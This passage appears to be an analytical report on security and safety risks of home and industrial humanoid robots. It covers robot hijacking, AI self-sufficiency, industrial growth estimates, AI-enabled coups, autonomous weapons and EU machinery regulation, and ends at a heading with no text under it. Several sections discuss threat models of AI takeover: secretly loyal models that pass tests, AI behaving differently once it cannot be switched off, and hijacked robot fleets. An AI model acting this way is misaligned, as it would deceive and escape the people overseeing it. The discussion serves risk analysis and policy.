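Homes already contain plenty of devices with cameras, microphones and an internet connection. Looking at what a humanoid can do without its body helps show what it adds to them. In a video posted by 1X's chief designer, someone asks a defective NEO head with no body to choose a film, and it turns on the television and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Koetsier reports that employees have used such heads to control their whole houses, and says the head already has everything a smart display has.

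An attacker who took over the head could therefore listen, watch one room and operate whatever was connected to it. People already run that risk with smart speakers. A hijacked smart lock is worse in that it can let someone in, but it controls only one door. Robot vacuums can also move. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, shouted abuse at families through the speakers and used one vacuum to chase a dog. But a vacuum can't climb stairs, open a drawer or pick anything up.

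A humanoid robot can carry its cameras into any room it may enter and look inside the cupboards. It can also use the tools it finds there, because household tools are made for hands. 1X makes this its selling point, and its *NEO’s Hands* presents the robot's hands as "An API to the Physical World". An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another, so the phrase describes a future in which a program can open a jar by sending a command, as it now does to look up the weather.

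A networked humanoid robot in a home weakens the kind of protection that relief valves and hand-operated switches gave the waterworks. Homes have many parts that no network reaches, such as the bolt on the front door, the gas tap, the fuse box and the smoke alarm's battery, but the robot can walk up to them. Anyone who gains remote access to the robot therefore gains physical access to the house, and TechRadar found Reddit users already worrying that burglars could use robots this way.

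The robot's limited autonomy is less of a safeguard than it seems. NEO needs human help with laundry because its software isn't good enough, but a human intruder who took over the controls would use their own judgement, just as 1X's employees do. The owner can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so the security of this function depends partly on the owner's phone and account. The approval step and the coloured lights help only if an intruder can't bypass them, and the lights also need somebody at home to see them. NEO's slow and rather clumsy body would still limit what an intruder could do. NEO took over a minute to fetch that bottle of water, but an intruder could have hours if nobody was home.

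### Flaws in Unitree's robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed weaknesses in several robots, including two humanoids and two robot dogs, made by Unitree, one of the largest Chinese manufacturers. Someone nearby could use flaws in the wireless set-up process to take complete control of a robot, and that robot could then take over others within range without further help from the attacker. The researchers said they had gone public after the company stopped answering them. Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out the updates.

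Another group, from the company Alias Robotics, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and reported that it regularly sent data to servers in China without notifying its owner. A robot can send out data this way without being hacked, and the owner is unlikely to discover it without specialist help.

An infection that spreads wirelessly from robot to robot would be alarming in a warehouse or a robotics laboratory, but it would hardly spread between homes today. The United States has around 130 million households, so even if 1X delivered its whole first year's output there, only about one household in 13,000 would have a NEO. An infected robot would almost never be within wireless range of another. This protection depends on the small number of robots, and it would disappear in an apartment building where one flat in ten had one.

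An attacker who goes through the manufacturer can attack home robots from any distance. 1X plans to improve NEO through software updates, which carry the same risk of a fleet-wide takeover as Waymo's updates. The Unitree disclosures concerned attackers at close range and did not describe an attack through the manufacturer.

### How many robots it would take

Home robots are still far too scarce for a large attack. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg interview in which Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand are actually working. If 3,000 are at work, there is one for every 2.7 million people. Zhou's estimate is one businessman's guess, but it fits a finding by the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Hindustan Times article,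 that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

Suppose that 10,000 NEOs were in homes, and someone took over all of them through an update. If one in a hundred managed to start a fire, there would be 100 house fires. This would be a terrible crime, but emergency services could handle it, since American fire departments deal with roughly 900 home fires on an ordinary day. At the same success rate, 100,000 robots would start 1,000 fires, which would more than double that day's total and might overwhelm crews in some cities. A much larger fleet could do as much damage as a natural disaster.

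The attack would also need something to direct the robots. A person can properly control only about one humanoid at a time, so 10,000 hijacked robots would take about 10,000 accomplices, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. Software that could control the robots would remove the need for accomplices, and it would most likely come from the general-purpose models that already move robot arms in laboratories. Autonomy therefore matters far more to someone who wants to use thousands of robots than to a burglar with one. Progress that let 1X run its robots without remote employees would also help an attacker, or an AI system acting against people's wishes, to use hijacked robots on a large scale.

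Such a fleet would be easier to resist than its size suggests. An adult can push over a 30-kilogram robot, shut a door on it or leave the house. Disconnecting NEO from the internet is harder. It has 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so switching off the router may not cut it off, and even if it did, NEO has enough onboard computing power to work offline. The battery lasts about four hours. NEO plugs itself in to recharge, so cutting power to the sockets would prevent it from recharging there.

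## Robots in place of workers and soldiers

AI systems need electricity, and people run the power stations. For now, an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity and stop running. Robots that could do the physical work would remove this limit. Machines that could fight would remove the need for obedient human soldiers, whom anyone taking power by force has always depended on.

### What keeps a data centre running

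A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because it needs people to run the power plants, replace broken parts and manufacture the replacements. The processors behind AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are scattered around the world. Their engineers learn much of the work from each other, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

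The post argues that even if a very capable AI could work all this out for itself, it couldn't be confident until it had tried, so it would have to practise first or risk its survival on untested skills. Practice would be hard to hide, because people are more likely to notice a chip factory than a lie about an AI's aims. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that the robots and their supporting industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be difficult to do in secret.

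An AI might get by with much less for a while. Suppose it had one computer, some solar panels and a few robots in a world without people. Abandoned cities would contain millions of chips and panels, so the robots could scavenge for years before the AI needed a chip factory. But they would also have to repair one another with salvaged parts, and no existing robot comes close to doing that.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to have that aim, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and be able to operate without people. Vermeer's team thought that engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone but that some communities would isolate themselves. To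 reach those survivors, the AI would have to keep running after society had collapsed.

### Ruling people instead of replacing them

Vermeer's requirement applies to extinction, but an AI could also take control and leave people alive to work for it. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000.

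The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands and then occupied it for five years. An AI without a body would need some other way to enforce its orders, such as human allies or a credible threat. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and use it to hire people; agents already hire people for small errands.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might persuade or force the necessary workers to cooperate, but expects this to be hard because there are so many of them in so many countries. This may overestimate the difficulty, because workers don't have to approve of whoever controls their employer. Power station workers go to work because they need the wages and their neighbours need the electricity, and most would probably keep going if an AI quietly gained control of the company. People who wanted to stop the AI would have to organise the workers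 to refuse, and cutting off its power might also cut off hospitals.

In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed. They also blocked food shipments to the west of the country, which contributed to a famine. Refusing to work gave the railway workers some power because the Germans relied on the railways, but the workers lost much of that power once the Germans had replacements.

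A hostile AI that depends on people has a good reason to keep them alive, but a weaker reason to obey them. This dependence restrains only an AI that cares about its own future. AI Impacts points out that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed a milestone at which even this restraint would end. Cotra (2026), *Self-sufficient AI*, defines it as the existence of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Their debate in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is partly about the shortcomings of humanoid robots and how much industrial skill nobody has written down.

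### Workers with an AI in their ear

Self-sufficient AI could arrive quickly if robots built more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in three stages. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call the paper a rough research note. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, partly because companies have far more data on office tasks than on manual ones.

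In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Someone assembling a pump might wear a phone whose camera lets a model watch each step and point out mistakes as they happen. The model could also use recordings from the whole factory to plan the work better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

- Individual workers would produce about twice as much, because AI would bring average workers closer to the best.
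- Better planning and organisation would add a factor of about three.
- The number of manual workers would roughly double as people whose office jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

These factors multiply to 12, rounded to 10. The calculation is generous because it assumes that doubling labour doubles output, even if the number of machines stays the same. In a common economic formula in which labour accounts for 60 percent of output, four times as much effective labour (twice as many workers, each twice as productive) gives only 4^0.6, or about 2.3, times the output. With the factor of three for better organisation, the total is about seven, which would still be an enormous change.

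This stage doesn't need any advances in robotics, because the AI acts through human workers. It could in principle reach them as quickly as a company can distribute an app. It's less clear how far they would accept it, since many people wouldn't want software correcting their every movement.

### Factories that build factories

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Factories would make parts for the machines that make other machines, until the whole network of factories, rather than any individual robot, could reproduce without human labour. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment is built for human workers, but Davidson and Hadshar expect more specialised machines to replace the humanoids.

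They estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI that can control a robot as well as a person controls their body.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method starts by comparing the value of factories with the value of what they produce. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has "billions" instead of "trillions", evidently by mistake.) If factories produced only more factories, they could replace their own value in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. Running day and night would help offset the cost of labour, which the calculation ignores, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on about a year or less.

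The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the office workers involved in making robots.

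The $240,000 figure assumes a more capable robot than anyone can buy. NEO, for example, is much too slow and has to stop to recharge. A large supply of robots would also drive down the price of their work, though that matters less if their main job is building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first.

They put early doubling times "on the order of a year" in the main text but end up with a few years in the appendix. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

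### Machines the size of bacteria

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in the number of robots to speed up as manufacturers gain experience and robots become cheaper to make. They cite an estimate that output across the whole economy has to double three times before costs halve. The figure for computer chips is 0.2 doublings, and the investment company ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but has not published its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

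Eventually, ordinary factories would approach the limit on how fast anyone can build large objects. The third stage would use machines on the scale of atoms, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, while fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies and rats are complex enough to have brains, so Davidson and Hadshar use them to suggest that complex machines might one day double in days or weeks.

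They also extend the cost trends until humanoids use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is enough to power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, or more than 10,000 for every person alive. Their middle estimate is that the number of robots would by then double every few hours, and their most aggressive estimate is less than a second. No factory could build robots that fast, which shows that the trends are of little use so far beyond the conditions in which people measured them. The third stage is also the least certain because nobody has built the machines it needs. Yudkowsky's laboratory plan depended on similar machines.

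### From 30,000 robots to 100 million

An example shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose the world starts with 30,000 humanoids, roughly the number that manufacturers shipped from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, and needs 100 million. Reaching that number requires growth by a factor of about 3,333, or 11.7 doublings. The last three rows of the table assume that the first doubling takes a year and later ones speed up as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

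| Assumed growth | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|
| One doubling every two years | 23 years |
| One doubling a year | 12 years |
| One doubling every three months | 3 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every five doublings | 8 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 5.6 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every doubling | 2 years |

The last row is hard to believe, because its eleventh doubling would add about 30 million robots in less than nine hours. The rows above it are more plausible, but all of them assume that robots don't wear out. If each robot lasted only three years, slow growth would become much slower, because many new robots would only replace old ones.

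The table also shows why people might react late. With one doubling a year, the world would have fewer than a million humanoids after five years, and more than 90 percent of the growth to 100 million would come in the last four years before that total was reached.

### What factories produce today

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher count of humanoid shipments than Smart Analytics Global, whose figures appear in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

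| | Counterpoint Research | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments, first half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | About 19,100 |
| AgiBot | About 9,700 | About 8,400 |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 | About 5,900 |
| Forecast for all of 2026 | Over 50,000 | 60,000 |

The two firms differ more on what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70 percent of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint puts only 13 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehousing and logistics, with 19 percent in service and guidance and most of the rest in entertainment and research. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers is arguably in commercial use. Counterpoint's figures imply that only about 4,000 of the robots shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses.

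Robot shipments have roughly quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. This looks like the start of Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, but new products often grow this quickly from a small base, and people still assemble the robots, make most of the parts and pay for them. A steady fall in the human work needed for each new robot, across the whole supply chain, would be a better sign of an industrial explosion.

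IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that more than 510,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2030, with shipments growing nearly 95 percent a year, or doubling in slightly more than a year. At that rate, shipments from 2026 to 2030 would total about a million, or about 1 percent of the 100 million in the illustration.

Older kinds of robot are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2025, after companies installed more than 600,000 that year. Most are scripted arms that do jobs such as welding car doors. The total grew by 9 percent and would double in about eight years at that rate. South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, but it still has more than nine factory workers for each robot.

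Trials of humanoids at work have been modest. GXO, an American company that runs warehouses for other businesses, began working with Apptronik in 2024 to develop uses for its Apollo robot, starting in a laboratory. At a GXO warehouse near Atlanta, another humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers by November 2025, after about 17 months of commercial work. That is a few hundred per working day, which a person moving one a minute could do in about five hours. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot has since installed groups of robots on electronics and car-parts production lines, and that UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for its factory humanoid to 5,000.

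Robots have also helped build robots for decades. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run parts of its factories for weeks at a time with almost nobody inside. But people elsewhere still mine the metal, make the chips and repair the machines, so Fanuc has automated one step of the process that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

### Magnets, electricity, chips and hands

The motors in humanoids typically use magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. After China restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage had affected production of Tesla's humanoid. If each robot needed two kilograms of these magnets, 100 million robots would need 200,000 tonnes, which is on the order of what the world now makes in a year. The last doubling, from 50 million to 100 million robots, would use about half of the world's magnet production if it took a year,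 but about twice what the world makes in that time if it took three months.

Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. They also cite the human body as evidence that carbon, oxygen and other common elements are enough to make a capable machine. The historical argument is persuasive for economies that grow by a few percent a year, but weaker for an industry that doubles every year, because a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. The argument from biology is limited by the fact that nobody knows how to manufacture anything like the human body.

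Electricity seems less of a problem at this scale. If 100 million robots each used 500 watts on average, they would need 50 gigawatts, or 1 to 2 percent of the world's average electricity generation. Smelting the metal and running the AI models would add to this, and a new factory may have to wait years for a grid connection, but the world would still have enough energy for 100 million robots.

Davidson and Hadshar concede the objection about supply chains more openly than any other. They warn that if one kind of equipment gets cheaper much more slowly than the rest, and nothing can replace it, it could hold back everything else. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and those machines depend on thousands of suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies can build a complex factory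 in under a year when they try hard, but their example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, and a chip factory usually takes several years.

Dexterity matters more than any of these, because their doubling times apply only once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. If Brooks is right that robots won't learn fine handling without a far better sense of touch, the second stage could start decades later than they expect. Until then, people would have to do some of the work, and the slowest human step would limit the whole process.

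### When people can't do the repairs

People can also come to depend on robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that robots may take over so many repair jobs that a country no longer has enough trained people to restore services after an attack. They imagine hijacked vehicles and drones setting off explosions at oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads. The ports handle about a third of American container shipping. The damage would last much longer if robots normally did the repairs and nobody trusted them any more.

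Braham's waterworks recovered quickly because its staff still knew how to run it. If robots had run a town's plant for 20 years, the town might have nobody who knew how. A country could therefore become too dependent on its machines to refuse them well before the machines could operate without people.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones and a ban on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They admit that almost any broad restriction would have an economic cost, which is a particular problem if rival countries don't adopt the same restriction. In the podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop the most advanced AI but win the one to build an automated industry.

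### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Officers of an elite unit balked at storming the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted to lift martial law within hours.

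*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, because force requires soldiers and governing requires civil servants. If AI could do both jobs, a small group or even one person could seize power without the cooperation of either group. The report focuses on AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. It argues that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

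Their report describes three dangers. An institution's leader could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could train AI systems to have a secret loyalty, and the systems might pass every ordinary test before acting on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would let them plan and hack better than anyone else.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power that depend on physical machines to different degrees. An elected leader who used AI to dismantle checks and balances might need hardly any robots, because much of the work would be surveillance, propaganda and replacing officials. A military coup would need existing forces to be partly automated. A private group that built its own army would also need factories, so this route becomes much easier if robots can build robots.

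### What armed drones decide for themselves

Most attack drones in Ukraine still rely on a person to choose the target. The pilot typically steers by live video, but jamming can cut the connection just before impact. Manufacturers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked and flies the last few hundred metres by itself. This software works without a radio link, which helps the drone hit the target but also means that the pilot can't call it back.

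Other weapons choose among targets of one narrow type. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, without a person selecting the particular radar. Naval guns such as the American Phalanx can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A machine can easily distinguish radars and missiles from most other things, but a surrendering soldier may look much like one who isn't surrendering.

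The best-known claim about autonomous drones attacking people comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a connection to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had killed anyone autonomously, and nobody has confirmed it since.

Drone attacks also require many people. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had as many operators as drones. Other people had built the drones, loaded the trucks and driven them into Russia. A general planning a coup with such weapons would still need hundreds of people to cooperate. Software that let one operator direct a hundred drones would replace most of the operators but not the mechanics, drivers and armourers.

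### Force may become automatic before work does

Armies may be able to replace soldiers before factories can replace workers, because destroying a truck takes much less dexterity than repairing one. Clumsy hands keep humanoid robots out of most factories, but that limitation hardly matters for drones that carry explosives. Ukraine reported making more than two million drones in 2024. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that manufacturers delivered roughly 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, less than a hundredth of that number.

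If robots replaced soldiers before workers, the argument that AI's dependence on human labour protects people would be weaker. An AI or a dictator with an automated army would still need engineers to make chips and keep power stations running, but could threaten them if they stopped working. Drones can't easily do some of the work of controlling people, such as searching a building or holding a prisoner for months. In July 2025, however, a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely controlled ground robots and drones with no infantry present.

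Forced workers can still resist quietly. An engineer who understands a chip factory better than the guards do can spoil a batch and blame a faulty valve. But the software in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, which tracks workers' movements to help them improve, would also make sabotage easier to detect.

### Whether a dictator could trust an automated army

The main reply to the coup argument is that the plotter would have to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably also make it very easy for AI systems to seize power themselves. The plotter would give them control of the armed forces and have few human soldiers left to keep them in check. A cautious plotter might decide the risk was too great.

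The risk that the AI would disobey is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but it gives everyone else little reassurance, since either the dictator or the AI would end up ruling. But rulers have often relied on guards who could kill them and sometimes did. An ambitious general might likewise trust an AI that had followed every order in training, even if it would behave differently once nobody could switch it off.

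Engineers could build military AI to refuse illegal orders, including an order to attack parliament, and in principle it could be more reliable than a frightened 19-year-old conscript. However, human soldiers each judge an order for themselves, while the machines in an automated army would share faults, as the cars in a driverless fleet do. One hidden instruction or bad update could therefore stop all of them from refusing. The tests with real robot arms found that today's models don't refuse consistently even in much simpler cases.

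Governments could reduce this danger by dividing control. An automated unit might need approval from two officials with separate keys, as some nuclear missiles do, and different units might use software from different companies. The army would be harder to coordinate, but a secret loyalty in one company's model wouldn't affect every unit. These checks would have to come early. Small forces have taken over governments while everyone else waited to see who was winning, so even the first few automated units could be enough for a coup.

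## How the law separates software from machines

The European Union's main law on machine safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers most machines that people work beside, from circular saws to robot arms. Usually called the Machinery Regulation, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes weapons and machinery designed for armies or police, so it wouldn't apply to automated units that took part in a coup. A separate set of rules covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. A robot that takes instructions from such a model is subject to both sets of rules, which address very different dangers.

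The EU's Machinery Regulation defines a machine as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, powered by something other than muscle. A product that lacks only its software still counts as a machine. Software sold separately to protect people from a machine, such as a program that stops a saw when a hand comes near, can itself count as a "safety component". The regulation therefore already treats some software as part of a machine, but mainly software meant to prevent injuries.

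### What a manufacturer has to prove

Conformity assessment is the process by which a manufacturer shows that a machine meets the legal safety requirements:

1. The manufacturer assesses the risks, including those from misuse that it could reasonably foresee.
2. It removes hazards where it can, adds guards or other protection against the rest, and warns users about whatever remains.
3. It compiles technical documents and follows the assessment procedure for that type of machine.
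4. It signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the machine and keeps the documents for at least ten years.

For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this itself and no outsider checks the result. The rules are stricter for a list of riskier products. The manufacturer of a hand-fed circular saw, for example, can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU formally recognises as a way to meet the law. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must make the assessment for six categories. Four of these are long-established hazards such as vehicle lifts, and the other two involve machine learning.

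The list doesn't include robots as a category, so a company could sell a humanoid robot in Europe based on its own assessment, unless one of the robot's safety functions belongs to a listed category.

### Safety functions that learn

The two machine-learning categories cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Suppose a robot uses a neural network to stop its arms when a child comes close. This protects people, so an independent body may have to examine the network. If the network is built into the robot, the examination covers only that system. Another network in the same robot might decide how to carry a pan. Its purpose is to do a chore, so the manufacturer can probably assess it without outside help, although its mistakes could also injure someone.

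The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep learning after the sale, or broadly, to cover any network that acquired its behaviour through training. The difference matters because robot companies typically train a network in a data centre and then install a version that stays fixed until the next update. The narrow reading would exempt such a network from the independent check. The rules on risk assessment give some support to the narrow reading, since they refer to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour.

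The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. These limits are sensible for a welding robot but harder to apply to a household robot advertised as able to attempt any request. The manufacturer could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", which would follow the wording but rule out very little.

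### Protecting the control software

The Regulation also requires "protection against corruption", meaning unwanted changes to software or data. The manufacturer must identify the software that keeps the machine safe and protect that software from accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must record any intervention in its software, and its control system must withstand attacks that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The log of safety software versions must cover five years. For self-evolving machines, records of safety-related decisions must be kept for one year.

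These rules address attacks like those on the American waterworks, where someone altered the programs on several controllers. But they apply to new products, and many plants keep their equipment for decades.

The rules also do more to prevent tampering than misuse. Someone who steals the owner's password can order a robot to open the front door without changing its software. One clause goes further, requiring that connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this makes the manufacturer responsible for what its robot does on instructions from a distant AI model.

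### Standards for robots that fall over

The legal requirements are general, and manufacturers rely on technical standards for the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets the legal presumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Three international standards matter most for humanoids:

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around | Revised in 2025 |
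| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | Industrial and medical use | 2014 edition; revision in final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Homes and other public places | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard now includes the requirements for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. Engineers have to judge the safety of the whole application, because an arm that is safe on its own becomes dangerous when it holds a blade.

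Neither of the older standards fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites. The new standard is meant to fill that gap. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is. The drafting group therefore chose a physical test for which robots the standard covers: whether they may fall over when they lose power.

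More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028, about 16 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Franklin called this a fast schedule.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the unfinished standard to workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't cover robots in family homes. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid that an employee always steers remotely. *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, links the European version to the Machinery Regulation but doesn't list it as harmonised.

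The relevant standard for home robots is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision of ISO 13482. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update tells companies to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Two companies could then follow the standard and choose very different limits for how hard a robot may grip a child's arm. But there is little data on injuries from humanoids in homes, so any number the committee chose now might be wrong.

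A guide to five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots found that none had been published, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September 2026. Companies still have to obey the law, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and keep up with the latest science, since a court might later ask what they should have known.

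### Rules for a machine that has to touch people

Engineers have traditionally protected workers from robots by keeping the two apart, either with a fence or with sensors that slow the robot down as someone approaches. For collaborative robots, they also limited the force so that a collision wouldn't cause serious injury. Both methods work best when contact is an accident, so they suit a robot that tightens bolts.

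A home robot often has to come close to people to be useful. If it stopped whenever someone was within reach, it couldn't hand them a cup. Force limits can also restrict useful work. Helping a 70-kilogram person out of a chair might mean supporting half their weight, or about 340 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for collaborative robots, allowed 210 newtons of steady force on the back. The robot would have to spread the load over several parts of the body or exceed the limit.

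Some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements also fit some robots badly. Nothing a machine holds may fall, which is hard to guarantee for a robot that carries plates. After a normal stop, a machine has to cut the power to its motors, which can make a two-legged robot collapse. But the Regulation allows exceptions. A machine can keep its power on during an operational stop if it monitors that it has stopped, and an emergency stop mustn't create additional risks. Where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

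Household humanoids are therefore legal in principle, but the flexible wording leaves the hardest decisions to the companies that sell them. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues that this area needs new rules. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he says the existing ones suit static, isolated machines and overlook untrained users. According to The Robot Report, a group of more than 60 people that he led for the engineering association IEEE recommended work on balance, falls and how people interact with humanoids. The research also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

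### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight. Machinery was originally going to be subject to these requirements as well as its own safety rules. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Eurogip, a French occupational-risk organisation, concludes that machinery manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

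The main dates are now:

- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation applies.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk duties begin for sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then.

For about 18 months, then, companies can sell new machines under the Machinery Regulation without meeting the added AI requirements. Even after that, the requirements may not apply to many robots. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law also requires an independent safety assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, any AI system whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component, even if its purpose is convenience. That could include the model that moves a robot's arms. But the model would still not be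 high-risk if the manufacturer is allowed to do the robot's safety assessment.

A home robot may not legally be machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum fits that description. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that does the cleaning might fit it too, though the exclusion was hardly written for a machine that can carry a kettle upstairs. The same robot could count as machinery when sold to hotels but not when sold to families.

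### Plans in China, recalls in the United States

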